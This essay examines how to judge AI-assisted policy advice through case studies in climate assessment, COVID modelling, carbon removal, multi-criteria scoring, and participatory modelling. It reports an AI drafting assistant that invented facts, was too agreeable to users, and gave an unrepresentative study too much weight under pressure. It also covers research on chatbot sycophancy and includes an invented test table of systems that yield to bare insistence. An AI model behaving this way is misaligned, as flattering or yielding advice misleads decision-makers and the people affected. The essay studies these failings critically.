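Both percentages need careful interpretation. The scientists made about 80% of their revisions by instructing the assistant, so it may have written some of the sentences credited to them. A draft sentence also counts as retained if its theme survives, even if the scientists rejected its claim. For example, the draft stated that there was a scientific consensus that the AMOC is weakening and that human activity is a significant cause. In the final report, this became a statement that evidence suggests the AMOC "may have weakened".

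Buck and colleagues also report that the scientists lowered their confidence in human causation from medium to low, but the two sentences they quote are about different claims. In the draft, the scientists had medium confidence that the AMOC had weakened. In the final report, they had low confidence in attributing a long-term decline solely to human activity. Readers can check this because the paper includes both versions, which is a good argument for publishing them.

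The assistant missed evidence that the circulation had been more stable than previously thought, and it invented the period that its draft was supposed to cover. When asked to combine ranges from several studies, it sometimes used a single number from one study. When a user pushed it to consider a study with conflicting results, it could give that study far more space than the rest of the evidence justified. Eight of the thirteen scientists saw it being too agreeable. None completely trusted it to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence, and four did not trust it at all.

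After the outline stage, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. One scientist thought the new model was massively better. Nine of the thirteen noticed no meaningful change, could not separate its effect from other improvements to the tool, or had not used both models enough to say. A council that consults a system twice a year has little chance of noticing a change of model if experts can overlook one within a five-week project.

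The record of versions is good evidence that informed people could overrule the assistant and did so on important points. It is much weaker evidence of legitimacy, because everyone who could edit the report was a climate scientist or worked with them on the experiment. A farmer whose rainfall depends on the AMOC can read the main versions but could not change them.

The record also starts with an outline that the assistant wrote. Of the 82 sentences in that first outline, 81 had a counterpart in the outline the scientists approved, and nobody knows what they would have written without it. Four of the scientists agreed that the assistant's draft had narrowed their thinking, and three disagreed. One complained to colleagues that the text asserted key findings before the group had assessed the evidence. All 104 versions came before the report was finished, so the experiment did not test whether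 the scientists would reopen it for a study that appeared a year later.

### An adviser that agrees with everyone

A system that yielded to every objection would build up a long but worthless record of revisions. Researchers call an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear "sycophancy". Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how it affects people's choices.

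The researchers recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one that the researchers had instructed to be more supportive.

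The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. But talking to it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices were about one standard deviation apart, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. People also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

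Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. The more supportive version, which favoured the user's side in 77% of its considerations, had no significant effect on the gap. It also tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot, while making people more certain of their choices.

These results give strong reason to doubt that sycophantic AI generally drives people to extremes. They are less reassuring about contested decisions, where people need to argue over the same advice. A homeowner inclined to support the wall and a swimmer inclined to oppose it could each get a list of points that mostly favoured their own side, and each might then tell the council that the AI agreed with them.

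### Evidence and insistence

The experiment varied the chatbot's instructions and recorded which way users leaned, but it did not test what happens when a user keeps insisting. A tester could test this by comparing a system's response to new evidence with its response to pressure alone.

Suppose the tester gives a system the town's first table and asks for the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the wall. In separate conversations, the tester then adds one of three messages. The first is a new survey that lowers the estimated cost of waiting under high rise to 100 million. This reduces the maximum regret of waiting to 30 million and makes it the right answer. The second is a survey that lowers the cost only to 120 million, so the wall is still the right answer, with a maximum regret of 40 million against 50 million for waiting. In the third, the tester says three times that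 waiting is obviously better but gives no reason. The tester uses the same version of the model throughout and repeats each conversation 20 times to see how much of any change is random. The results below are invented.

| Message | Right answer | System A chooses waiting | System B chooses waiting |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Wall | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Cost of waiting falls to 100 million | Wait | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
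| Cost of waiting falls to 120 million | Wall | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Insistence without a reason | Wall | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

System B responds to almost anything that points towards waiting, but a tester who tried only the first survey would rate the systems as equally good at revising their advice.

Most policy questions have no answer key to check advice against, but revisable advice can be partly checked because it lists the conditions that would change it. A tester can tell the system that one of those conditions now holds and see whether the recommendation changes. This checks only whether the system is consistent. People would still have to judge whether the conditions were sensible.

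Insistence can also carry information. A resident who says for the third time that the beach matters to her is telling the council something about how much people value it, which is one of the conditions. The tester therefore has to write messages that insist without adding a reason or new information about people's values. It would also help to vary who insists, because a system that yields to the mayor but not to a swimmer is unfair as well as unreliable.

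### Revision and the need to plan

Officials may worry that advice looks weak if it keeps changing. The InterAcademy Council notes that polls in Britain and the United States showed falling confidence in climate science around the time of the glacier affair. But leaked emails between climate scientists had caused a separate controversy shortly before, so the polls cannot show how much damage the error did, let alone whether correcting it made things worse. Critics called the IPCC's response slow and inadequate.

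A more serious difficulty is that revisions disrupt planning. Builders cannot work from a design that changes every month, and a family deciding whether to sell its house needs to know if the wall will be built. But much new evidence does not change a recommendation. If a new survey lowers the estimated cost of waiting only slightly, the town's advisers can publish the figure without reopening the decision.

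Advisers can set review dates in advance, with an exception for urgent dangers. Plans tested against many possible futures through robust decision making should need fewer changes. The IPCC's cut-off date is useful because it gives governments a fixed text to negotiate over, although that text can go out of date.

The right to request a revision most helps people with time and money. Some respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire feared that organised groups would swamp an open review with comments, and suggested requiring reviewers to supply evidence. A similar requirement for revision requests would stop a developer from delaying a decision simply by demanding another review. It would need to allow testimony as well as published studies, or it would exclude residents who know the coast but have not published research on it.

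Revising the advice does not help once an irreversible decision has been carried out. If the town demolishes the houses nearest the water, a better forecast afterwards will not help the people who lived in them. The council should therefore invite challenges to the advice before demolition starts, or begin with a step it can undo, such as buying the houses and leaving them standing.

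## Whether its assumptions can be debated

A council that invites challenges to its advice will get useful ones only if the advice is debatable, meaning that an opponent can identify each assumption, value weight and omitted option and dispute them one at a time. Meinard and Tsoukiàs ask advisers to look for counterarguments, and debatable advice lets other people supply them.

Debatability differs from some better-known properties:

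- Transparency means that somebody releases information, such as the data, the code or the prompts.
- Explainability means that people can understand why a model produced a particular output.
- Contestability means that a person can appeal against a decision that affects her.

Advice can have all of these and still be hard to argue with. In an example with invented figures, a county must close one of two libraries and asks an AI system which one.

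| | Hill Street | Mill Lane |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly cost | £200,000 | £150,000 |
| Visits a year | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost per visit | £4 | £5 |
| Average stay | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Cost per hour of use | £12 | £3.33 |

An official gives the system each library's costs and visit numbers, and it recommends closing Mill Lane, which costs more per visit than Hill Street. The county publishes the complete transcript, including a clear and truthful explanation. A Mill Lane reader appeals, and the appeal panel finds the arithmetic is right. But Mill Lane is much cheaper per hour of use, because people there stay for an hour and a half, while most people at Hill Street drop in to return a book.

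The average stay isn't in the transcript because nobody raised it, so a reader could study every line without noticing that counting visits was a choice. To make the advice debatable, the official would have to add something like this: "We measured use by visits. Measuring it by the hours visitors spend in each library reverses the result. We did not consider opening both libraries for fewer hours."

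### Imperial College's COVID-19 report

In March 2020 the UK government changed course on COVID-19 within about ten days, partly because of a forecast from Imperial College London. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, adapted a computer model that they had developed for influenza pandemics. In the model, simulated people live in households, go to school or work, and infect each other at rates the modellers choose. The main assumptions included these:

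- At the start, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average.
- The disease kills 0.9% of the people it infects.
- Of the patients in hospital, 30% need critical care, and half of those die.
- When somebody falls ill, half of households obey a request to quarantine.

With no restrictions and no change in people's behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues thought unlikely, the model predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The best package of limited measures would halve the deaths, but demand for critical care would still be at least eight times what hospitals could supply. The team concluded that suppression, meaning restrictions strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

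Outsiders could argue with much of this on the day it appeared, because the team had printed its main assumptions. They could even check the headline figure roughly by hand. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and the model predicted that 81% of them would catch the virus:

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

This is within a tenth of the team's figure. The team's range for the death rate, 0.4% to 1.4%, gives about 210,000 to 740,000 deaths. Ian Hall pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9* that nobody knew how many people in the community had the virus, so the modellers had to make assumptions about its severity. But Ferguson and colleagues reported that varying the death rate between 0.25% and 1% made little difference to how the policies compared, so a sceptic who was right about severity would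 still have had to show that another policy was better.

Critics could also attack what the team had left out. One day after the report, Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam (2020), in *Review of Ferguson et al.*, agreed that suppression was essential but objected that the model ignored contact tracing, which finds and isolates infected people before they have symptoms. Ferguson and colleagues had said tracing would become more feasible once cases fell, but they had not modelled it. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* later explained that testing and tracing was "not a UK policy option in March". The government's view of what was possible had therefore helped decide which options the scientists compared, so the comparison it received didn't test that view.

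The most important value judgement was in the word "viable". Ferguson and colleagues stated that they had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, and they warned that the social and economic effects of suppression would be profound. The model could not show that avoiding a quarter of a million deaths justified restrictions that might last, on and off, for 18 months, even though most people would probably agree that a country should try very hard to avoid so many deaths. Someone else had to assess the effects of the restrictions, and the government apparently never received an adequate assessment. The chair of the UK's official COVID-19 inquiry found that the advice lacked proper economic and social modelling, according to the prime minister's statement in Parallel Parliament (2025).

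### What the code added

Outsiders could not run the model in March, so other modellers had to work from the printed report. On 22 March, the day before the prime minister announced the lockdown, Ferguson described the model's code as "thousands of lines of undocumented C" in a post that Jackson (2020) quotes in *Better software, better COVID-19 research*. Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020) submitted their *Commentary on Ferguson, et al.* on 24 March, and a journal published it on 8 April.

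The team released a cleaned-up version of the code in April, but not the original. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote in a post for Communications of the ACM that critics complained that the program had few comments, that the same starting values could give different results, and that some assumptions were buried in the code and had to be reverse-engineered.

At the end of May, Stephen Eglen of Cambridge certified that he could reproduce the report's results (CODECHECK, 2020). Most of his numbers differed from the originals by less than 5%, which answered the charge that the results were an accident of bad programming. The University of Cambridge noted that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. His check therefore did not settle any argument about the assumptions, since a program can consistently reproduce a wrong answer that comes from a bad assumption.

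Access to the code made a more useful challenge possible. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 inputs and narrowed them to the 19 that mattered most. They then ran the model thousands of times with different values for those 19. For one set of strict restrictions, the average predicted death toll was almost double the original figure. Three inputs explained between half and two-thirds of the variation: how well social distancing worked, how soon sick people began to isolate, and how long people were infected before they became infectious.

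In March, Ferguson and colleagues published their assumption that social distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. Anyone could have disputed that number, but without running the model, nobody outside the team could have known that it mattered so much more than hundreds of others. An opponent needs to know what the assumptions are and which of them would change the result.

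### Carbon removal in emissions pathways

Climate scientists use emissions pathways to show how greenhouse gas emissions could change over the century if the world is to meet a temperature goal. In many pathways, emissions fall too slowly to meet the goal, and people later make up the difference by removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, for example by growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon released when they burn. Few removal methods have worked at close to the necessary scale.

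Part of the reason lies in how such models count money. Many of them look for the cheapest route over the whole century, and they discount future costs, which means that they treat a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions today costs $100 and that removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300. At a yearly discount rate *r*, the later cost counts as

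300 ÷ (1 + *r*)^50

At a rate of 5% this is about $26, so the model's plan leaves the problem to people 50 years from now. At 1% it is about $182, so the plan cuts emissions today. The plan changes at a rate of about 2.2%. A government minister who sees only a graph of falling emissions would not know that it depends on a judgement about how much costs to later generations matter, or how heavily it depends on the guess of $300, which nobody can check for decades.

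Critics gave the name "mitigation deterrence" to the danger that the promise of carbon removal later will weaken efforts to cut emissions now. Naming the problem helps people ask whether a particular plan suffers from it. *Questionable devices* (Waller, Moats and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2021, McLaren and colleagues wrote openly political scenarios about how carbon removal could delay action and asked stakeholders to discuss them. Critics also argue about "residual emissions", which a net-zero plan treats as too hard to eliminate and leaves for removal to cancel out. An industry that gets its emissions classed as residual has less reason to cut them.

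McLaren and colleagues also studied how people deflected the worry, and when participants refused to engage with the scenarios, they attributed this to the participants' positions as stakeholders. Waller and colleagues object that this left no room for anyone to question the framing of the workshop itself. The objection is fair, because a participant might have thought the scenarios unrealistic, and critics who expose other people's assumptions should be open to questions about their own.

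### ChatGPT in eight discussion groups

Waller and colleagues brought an AI system into a public discussion of carbon removal to see what would happen. They held day-long workshops in London, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast, each with two groups of about eight people. An agency had recruited the participants without telling them the topic. After an introductory talk, each group agreed on one question for ChatGPT. The groups then spent several hours on three land-based methods of removal, including peatland restoration and biomass crops, using material that experts had chosen. At the end of the day, they read and discussed ChatGPT's answer.

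The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, an older model whose mistakes are a poor guide to what current systems would get wrong. The participants' reactions are more useful, and the researchers describe several occasions when the AI's answer led people to criticise how the discussion was set up.

One group asked how low-income families in the UK could help to remove carbon. ChatGPT listed measures such as car-pooling, which reduce emissions but do not remove carbon from the air. Participants noticed this and began to question how the AI had understood the problem. The list also included buying an electric or fuel-efficient car, if possible. One woman objected that this did not "scream low income", and that someone looking for a cleaning job would have no time for local environmental groups. The group then disagreed about what "low-income" meant and whether the family was the right unit.

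Another group found ChatGPT's answer more exciting than the experts' material. It used words like "promising" to describe methods they had not heard of, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. One participant called the methods the group had spent the day on "wishy-washy". Comparing the two made the participants notice the cautious tone of the experts' material, which they had not remarked on before, though ChatGPT's promotional tone may also have swayed them.

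The last occasion was partly a joke. After a group had asked ChatGPT to explain to a ten-year-old which country was leading on carbon removal, and mocked the answer for underestimating ten-year-olds, one participant put the same question to Snapchat's chatbot and read out the reply. Waller and colleagues think the laughter revealed something condescending about the workshop itself, which treated its participants as people who needed informing.

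Most of the time, though, people used ChatGPT to look things up, and nearly every group described the lists it produced as a summary, an overview or something similar. Only one person directly challenged the use of the tool. He asked whether a commercial product would favour the company behind it, and the moderator answered that its designers would say they were trying to make it unbiased. He replied, "They would say that," and the group moved on.

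One of the eight groups asked for "the 10 best carbon removal methods in rank order" without defining "best". Another listed cost effectiveness, safety, sustainability and reusability, but did not say how much each should count. None of the groups asked what assumptions an answer would rely on.

Waller and colleagues selected their examples from transcripts and had no comparison groups, so the workshops cannot show how often AI prevents or provokes criticism. They do suggest that people can criticise AI advice when they have relevant knowledge. The participants caught the confusion between reducing and removing because they had spent the day learning about removal, and the woman who objected to the list knew why it would not suit a low-income family. A current model would make fewer obvious mistakes, but those mistakes prompted some of the questions. Readers of a fluent, accurate list would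 have less reason to ask who chose the items. An adviser could help by giving them a second analysis with different assumptions for comparison.

### Scores and weights from a language model

Multi-criteria analysis should make advice easier to debate because it separates each policy's score on each criterion from the weights, which determine how much each criterion counts. Building such an analysis takes time and expertise that many town councils lack. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (Bina, Luong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model could supply the scores for a first draft, which people would then discuss and revise.

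They chose 13 local policies, such as safer streets, green roofs and a ban on plastic bags, from a list of more than 120. They also chose 11 criteria, nine about quality of life and two about climate: mitigation, or reducing emissions, and adaptation, or coping with the effects of warming. GPT-4 scored each policy on each criterion from 1 to 10. Bina and colleagues then ranked the policies by a method called TOPSIS, which compares each policy with an imaginary best policy that has the top score on every criterion and an imaginary worst one that has the lowest:

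closeness = distance from worst ÷ (distance from best + distance from worst)

An opponent could change almost anything, though some changes would take more work than others.

| Choice | Who made it | How an opponent could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | GPT-4 | Read the saved explanation, replace the number and recalculate |
| Weights | The researchers, who made them all equal | Change them in the published spreadsheet |
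| Criteria | The researchers | Add one, and score all 13 policies on it |
| Policies | The researchers | Add one, and score it on all 11 criteria |

The weights are the easiest assumptions to change and probably the most important. Nine of the 11 criteria concern quality of life, so equal weights give the two climate criteria together only 2/11 of the total, or 18%, in a ranking of climate and sustainability policies. Equal weights are therefore less neutral than they look, because dividing quality of life into fewer criteria would have raised the climate share. Bina and colleagues show the effect of the weights by also ranking the policies on the climate criteria alone. Switching the town's own vehicles to electricity then rises from seventh place to second.

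A simple weighted average, which is easier to follow than TOPSIS, shows how far an opponent would have to move the weights to change the ranking. "Complete streets", a policy of designing roads for everyone who uses them, averages 7.5 on climate and about 8.9 on quality of life. Electric vehicles for the town average 8.5 and about 7.1. The vehicles score higher overall only if climate gets more than 7/11 of the weight, or about 64%. A councillor who prefers the vehicles would then know that she has to defend giving climate nearly twice as much weight as everything else on the list combined, and her opponents could challenge her on it.

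The scores are harder to judge. GPT-4 gave reasons for them, which offer an opponent much more to challenge than a number alone would. When it scored a ban on petrol leaf blowers for adaptation, it counted the cost of electric equipment to poorer households as a weakness. An opponent could object that this is a question of fairness and belongs under the separate criterion for moral considerations, where it might be counted again. But even a plausible reason may not have affected the score. A critic can test whether it did by changing the fact behind it and asking for a new score.

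Bina and colleagues compared GPT-4's ranking with one made by members of their own laboratory, mostly students. Both rankings had the same four policies at the top, which Bina and colleagues reasonably treat as rough agreement. The rankings diverged lower down. For example, of the 11 policies that both ranked, the laboratory members put food rescue programmes fifth and GPT-4 put them tenth. The laboratory members scored only quality of life, so their ranking cannot confirm the model's climate scores. They also belonged to the group that devised the criteria, so people who distrust those criteria would learn little from the agreement.

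Newer systems also let the language model set the weights. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), the model picks three to five criteria and compares their importance in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. Readers can debate these weights if they can see every comparison, since they could then dispute, for example, that cost is three times as important as access. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure that is more troubling for contested decisions. Several copies of a language model propose weights as if they were experts, and the procedure then removes the outliers and moves the rest towards the average until they agree. This may reduce error on a technical question, but in a dispute about values it could remove the only set of weights that reflects a minority's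 view.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) takes a better approach to disagreement. In its system, several AI agents argue about a policy, each playing a different stakeholder. Decision-makers receive a preferred policy along with the reasons and figures behind each position. The reasons are still a model's guess at what such people would say, but a council that can see the rejected arguments can at least question whether they should have been rejected.

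### Does debate help those who want delay?

Officials who need to act quickly may fear that listing the assumptions would let opponents dispute them one after another.

The Imperial model gives this fear some support. People who thought the lockdown an overreaction seized on the model's untidy code, and Wooldridge writes that software quality "had become a political weapon", although later analysis suggested that the code was not fundamentally flawed. Ferguson defended the code by saying there had been no time for anything more. Delay was a real danger. He later speculated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives, and the inquiry called the government's response "too little, too late".

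But the arguments about the code did not delay the lockdown, which had begun before the code came out. Shen and colleagues objected before it began, but they wanted the government to do more. Keeping the code private also gave sceptics a complaint that had nothing to do with epidemiology. The politician David Davis questioned "secret and potentially flawed calculations", and Wooldridge thinks the apparent reluctance to release the original code fuelled conspiracy theories. He did not measure this, and some people would no doubt have believed the theories anyway. The team still had to defend its software in public, and by then it also had to explain why it had not released the original.

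The assumption about carbon removal made delay look acceptable, and the critics who exposed it were arguing for faster emissions cuts. Secrecy therefore helps whichever side the hidden assumption favours, and officials cannot count on it to support prompt action.

Hidden assumptions cause problems inside government too. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the chair, Heather Hallett, asked the witness Robert Harrison whether decision-makers might oppose a proposal on grounds that nobody else knew about or could test. He agreed that this was a risk.

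Hidden value choices probably damage trust more than hidden errors do when people discover them, though there is little direct evidence on how much trust such discoveries destroy. A programmer can fix a bug and run the model again, and most people will accept the new result if it barely differs from the old one. But a swimmer who learns after the vote that the case for the sea wall left out the beach may reasonably wonder what else the advisers decided for her. The advisers could have avoided this by adding a sentence to the advice saying that they had left out the beach.

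Officials can open the assumptions to debate without waiting for everyone to finish arguing. A council can publish them, set a deadline for objections and then vote. It can also put the assumptions that could change the recommendation on the first page, since readers would struggle to find them in an alphabetical list of 940 inputs. The full list should still be available, because an adviser who chooses what goes on the first page can leave out the assumption that is hardest to defend.

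## Whether those affected helped produce it

Co-production means that affected people and experts jointly set the question, supply knowledge and shape the analysis, as Nebraska's farmers did when they asked modellers what a cap on pumping would do. In the town's case, it would let a swimmer help choose the question and the options. If she only reads the published assumptions, she can object that they leave out the beach, but by then someone else has made those choices.

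Other ways of involving her fall short of this. If the advisers publish a draft and invite comments, they are consulting her, but they alone decide what to do with her comment. If the secretary of the swimming club joins the advisers, he represents her. That may give her real influence, but only if he knows her views and the members can replace him. If an official asks a language model what swimmers would say, the official is simulating her, and she may never find out.

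### Where people can take part

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) describe seven components of building models with stakeholders (participatory modelling), from defining the problem to keeping the process transparent. For advice of any kind, it is enough to distinguish five points at which those affected can take part.

| Point of entry | What a resident of the coastal town could do there |
|---|---|
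| Setting the question | Ask how to protect the town and its beach, not only its buildings |
| Choosing measures | Have the loss of the beach counted alongside building costs and flood damage |
| Supplying knowledge | Report how far past storms reached and how many people use the beach |
| Testing results | Check whether the model reproduces a storm she remembers |
| Deciding on release | Insist that the council publish the table that counts the beach |

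Participation matters more at the earlier points. A resident who joins only to test the results may correct the estimate of flood damage, and so strengthen the case for the wall, without getting the beach included in the table. Pei and colleagues note that few stakeholders take part in every component, and that not every project needs them to. Saying that "stakeholders took part" is therefore uninformative without specifying at which points they did so and what they changed.

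### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the late 1980s, many Americans with AIDS wanted experimental drugs that they could get only by joining a clinical trial. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists, most without scientific training, came to help design those trials.

One activist, Terry Sutton, wanted to join a trial of a drug that he hoped would stop him going blind. The researchers excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition, which could have biased the results. Sutton said his roommate was putting off all treatment so that he would still qualify when a better trial opened. Other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them. Patients therefore knew that rules meant to keep the data clean were giving people reasons to spoil it, and the researchers needed to know this.

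The activists first had to persuade researchers to listen. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the scientific words he didn't understand. His list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow members of the protest group ACT UP. A virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the mistakes in Harrington's first lecture to researchers, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

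Activists also tied moral arguments to scientific ones. They argued that opening trials to women, drug users and ethnic minorities would be fairer and would show how a drug worked in the people who would eventually take it. Researchers were already divided over how to run trials. Some wanted "fastidious" trials, with similar patients and strict rules, while others wanted "pragmatic" trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. The activists backed the pragmatic side and found allies among doctors and statisticians.

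AIDS activists won broader entry rules for trials, more varied participants and permission for patients to take other medicines during a trial. Some became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and helped decide which studies to fund. They had bargaining power as well as good arguments, because protests in 1988 and 1990 each drew more than a thousand people and no trial could succeed unless patients enrolled and followed its rules.

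It was less clear whom the activists represented. Their leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist said later, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." As some of the leaders learned more science, they came to favour the stricter trials they had once attacked, and fellow activists accused them of losing touch. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted them. People who take part in an analysis should be able to change their minds, but the patients they speak for have not learned the same science and may reasonably feel abandoned.

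Epstein's account explains how the activists gained influence, but it does not show that the revised trials found better drugs. The movement also had advantages that most stakeholders lack, including existing gay organisations, experienced fund-raisers and members who were doctors or scientists.

### Louisiana's coastal plan

Louisiana's state government made a formal attempt at participation. In 2012 its Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) produced a 50-year, $50 billion plan to reduce flooding and stop the coast from turning into open water. *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration* (Groves, Sharon and Knopman, 2012) describes the software that RAND developed for the plan. Computer models estimated each possible project's effects under two sets of environmental conditions. The planning tool then searched for the groups of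 projects that would prevent the most flood damage and build the most land, for budgets between $20 billion and $100 billion. Stakeholders and officials compared the results and argued over the trade-offs, in the "deliberation with analysis" that Lempert recommends.

CPRA consulted a team of 33 people from government, business, research and non-governmental organisations, and separate groups from the fishing, shipping, and oil and gas industries, according to Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Final draft of the 2012 Coastal Master Plan approved by CPRA*. CPRA counted more than 120 meetings with citizens, officials and these groups. Its board and the state legislature both adopted the plan unanimously.

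The tool calculated effects on oysters, shrimp and saltwater fisheries, and planners could set limits on outcomes. But it searched for ways to provide flood protection and new land, leaving people to weigh the harm to oysters afterwards. Oyster growers could see their losses in the results with no assurance that the tool had searched for a way to avoid them.

The conflict reached a crisis over the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, which Restore the Mississippi River Delta calls the cornerstone of the state's master plan in *Louisiana Cancels Landmark Restoration Project, Undermining Decades of Coastal Progress* (2025). The $3 billion project would have sent muddy Mississippi water into the Barataria Basin to rebuild more than 20 square miles of land. Fishing communities feared that so much fresh water would destroy their fisheries. Brook (2025) reports in *‘He really turned the tide’* that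 Mitch Jurisich, chair of the Louisiana Oyster Task Force, was suing the state. Jeff Landry, who became governor in 2024, objected to the price and said the project would "break" the state's culture of shrimp and oyster harvesting.

Louisiana cancelled the project on 17 July 2025, after spending about $618 million. CPRA's *State, Louisiana Trustee Implementation Group Announce Termination of Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Funding* (2025) gives the state's reasons as cost, permits and litigation. The state partly caused the permit problem, because the US Army Corps of Engineers suspended the permit after the state had ordered work to stop. In October the state withdrew its permit applications for a second diversion, as Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *State of Louisiana Cancels Mid-Breton Sediment Diversion* (2025) reports.

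Participation had produced a plan with broad formal support and given the fishing industry a place to speak, but it had not obtained the consent of the people who stood to lose most. The fisheries group could advise the state but could not refuse a project, and a unanimous vote for a package of many projects is not agreement to each of them. The diversion was to be in Plaquemines Parish, whose 23,000 residents "have had little say" in plans that affect their future, according to LA SAFE's *Plaquemines Parish Resilience Planning Framework*. Yet CPRA's *2012 Coastal Master Plan* (2012) lists the parish's president among its officials. Having a representative evidently did not make residents feel they had a say. For its 2017 plan, CPRA set up a group for communities as well as groups for industries.

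Supporters of the diversion would instead attribute its end to politics. Kim Reyher, who leads a coastal restoration group, said that the science had not changed but the political landscape had. She may be right, since a new governor who disliked the price might have cancelled the project even if every oyster grower had approved of it. So the case can't show that more participation would have saved the diversion. But its opponents got what they wanted through a lawsuit and a sympathetic governor, not through advisory meetings. People who live behind the vanishing marsh are stakeholders too, and the cancellation may have left them worse off.

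### Turning residents' descriptions into models

Residents describe a problem in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn their descriptions into equations before a tool like Louisiana's can use them. This takes skilled people a long time, and few residents can check the result. Pei and colleagues propose that a language model should write the first draft, in four steps:

1. Stakeholders describe the problem, and the language model lists the parts of a formal model, such as the choices available, the aims and the uncertainties.
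2. The language model describes the problem again from the perspectives of different stakeholders.
3. It combines these perspectives into one model.
4. It writes the model as a computer program.

Researchers are supposed to work with stakeholders throughout, checking each output and asking for corrections.

Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems. One concerns a town that makes money from farming and industry but pollutes its lake. If *X* is the pollution in the lake this year, next year's pollution is

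*X* + *a* + *X*^*q* ÷ (1 + *X*^*q*) − *bX* + *ε*

The town adds pollution *a*, nature adds *ε*, and the lake removes a share *b*. The fraction in the equation is pollution that the lake recycles into the water. Just above a threshold, recycling outpaces removal, and the damage becomes irreversible. With the values Pei and colleagues used in their tests (*q* = 2 and *b* = 0.42), the threshold is about 0.54. If *b* were only 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 0.33. An angler who remembers how long the lake took to clear after a spill could help estimate *b*, even if she couldn't read the equation.

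The language model produced acceptable programs only with human help. When Pei and colleagues gave it a full description of one problem, the first step needed fewer than one correction on average. When they gave it a brief description of the other problem, which concerned an electricity market, that step needed 4.5. The programs needed another one to three corrections. Some of the errors would have produced wrong results without stopping the program, and a resident would have had little chance of noticing them.

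No stakeholders took part in these tests. The researchers already had a correct description of each problem and corrected the language model until its answers matched that description. One answer was that some figures assumed to be constant might change over the long term. The researchers treated this as a mistake because it contradicted their description, but someone in a real workshop might have thought it a good point.

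The researchers also told the language model which two perspectives on the lake to use, "local community" and "environmental regulator". The resulting model treated the local community as industry and agriculture seeking to profit from activities that pollute. People who fish in the lake or drink from it are also part of the community, and they would probably have objected if asked. A quick draft could still help them, because they could correct a wrong description in plain language much more easily than a wrong equation.

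### Rehearsing an evacuation

Between May 2024 and August 2025, Li, Das and Shirado built a series of simulations with the people who would use them, five members of a university's emergency preparedness team (*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, 2025). In the final version, a language model generated each simulated person's actions and speech, while fixed rules governed how they moved.

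| Simulation | Simulated people | Officials' response |
|---|---:|---|
| Rumours spreading online during a lockdown | 100 | Doubted that anyone could check it against real behaviour |
| Students leaving a graduation ceremony | 500 | Pointed out missing aisles, volunteers and disabled people |
| The same ceremony, with these added | 3,000 | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| The same ceremony, with families added | About 13,000 | Agreed that it matched an ordinary departure |
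| Severe weather and bomb threats | About 13,000 | Adopted two changes and sent a third for review |

The officials helped set the question, because their doubts led the project to switch from rumours to the graduation ceremony. They also supplied knowledge that had not come up in interviews. After watching simulated students leave by themselves, one official remarked that each graduate would probably bring at least two relatives. At the real ceremony, more than half of the attendees were family or friends, and the worst crowding occurred where students went to find them. Li and colleagues conclude that an imperfect simulation can be useful because experts notice what is wrong with it.

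In the storm simulation, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. An official suggested another exit behind the stage. The researchers tested it and found it less efficient than the northwest exit, so the team dropped the idea. The university sent the northwest exit for a feasibility review. It also adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and new guidance for volunteers.

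This is good evidence that officials can co-produce a simulation and act on it, but weaker evidence that the university is safer, because no emergency has tested the changes. The officials trusted the simulation of a bomb threat largely because an earlier version had matched a calm departure. Frightened people may behave very differently, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no chance to observe this.

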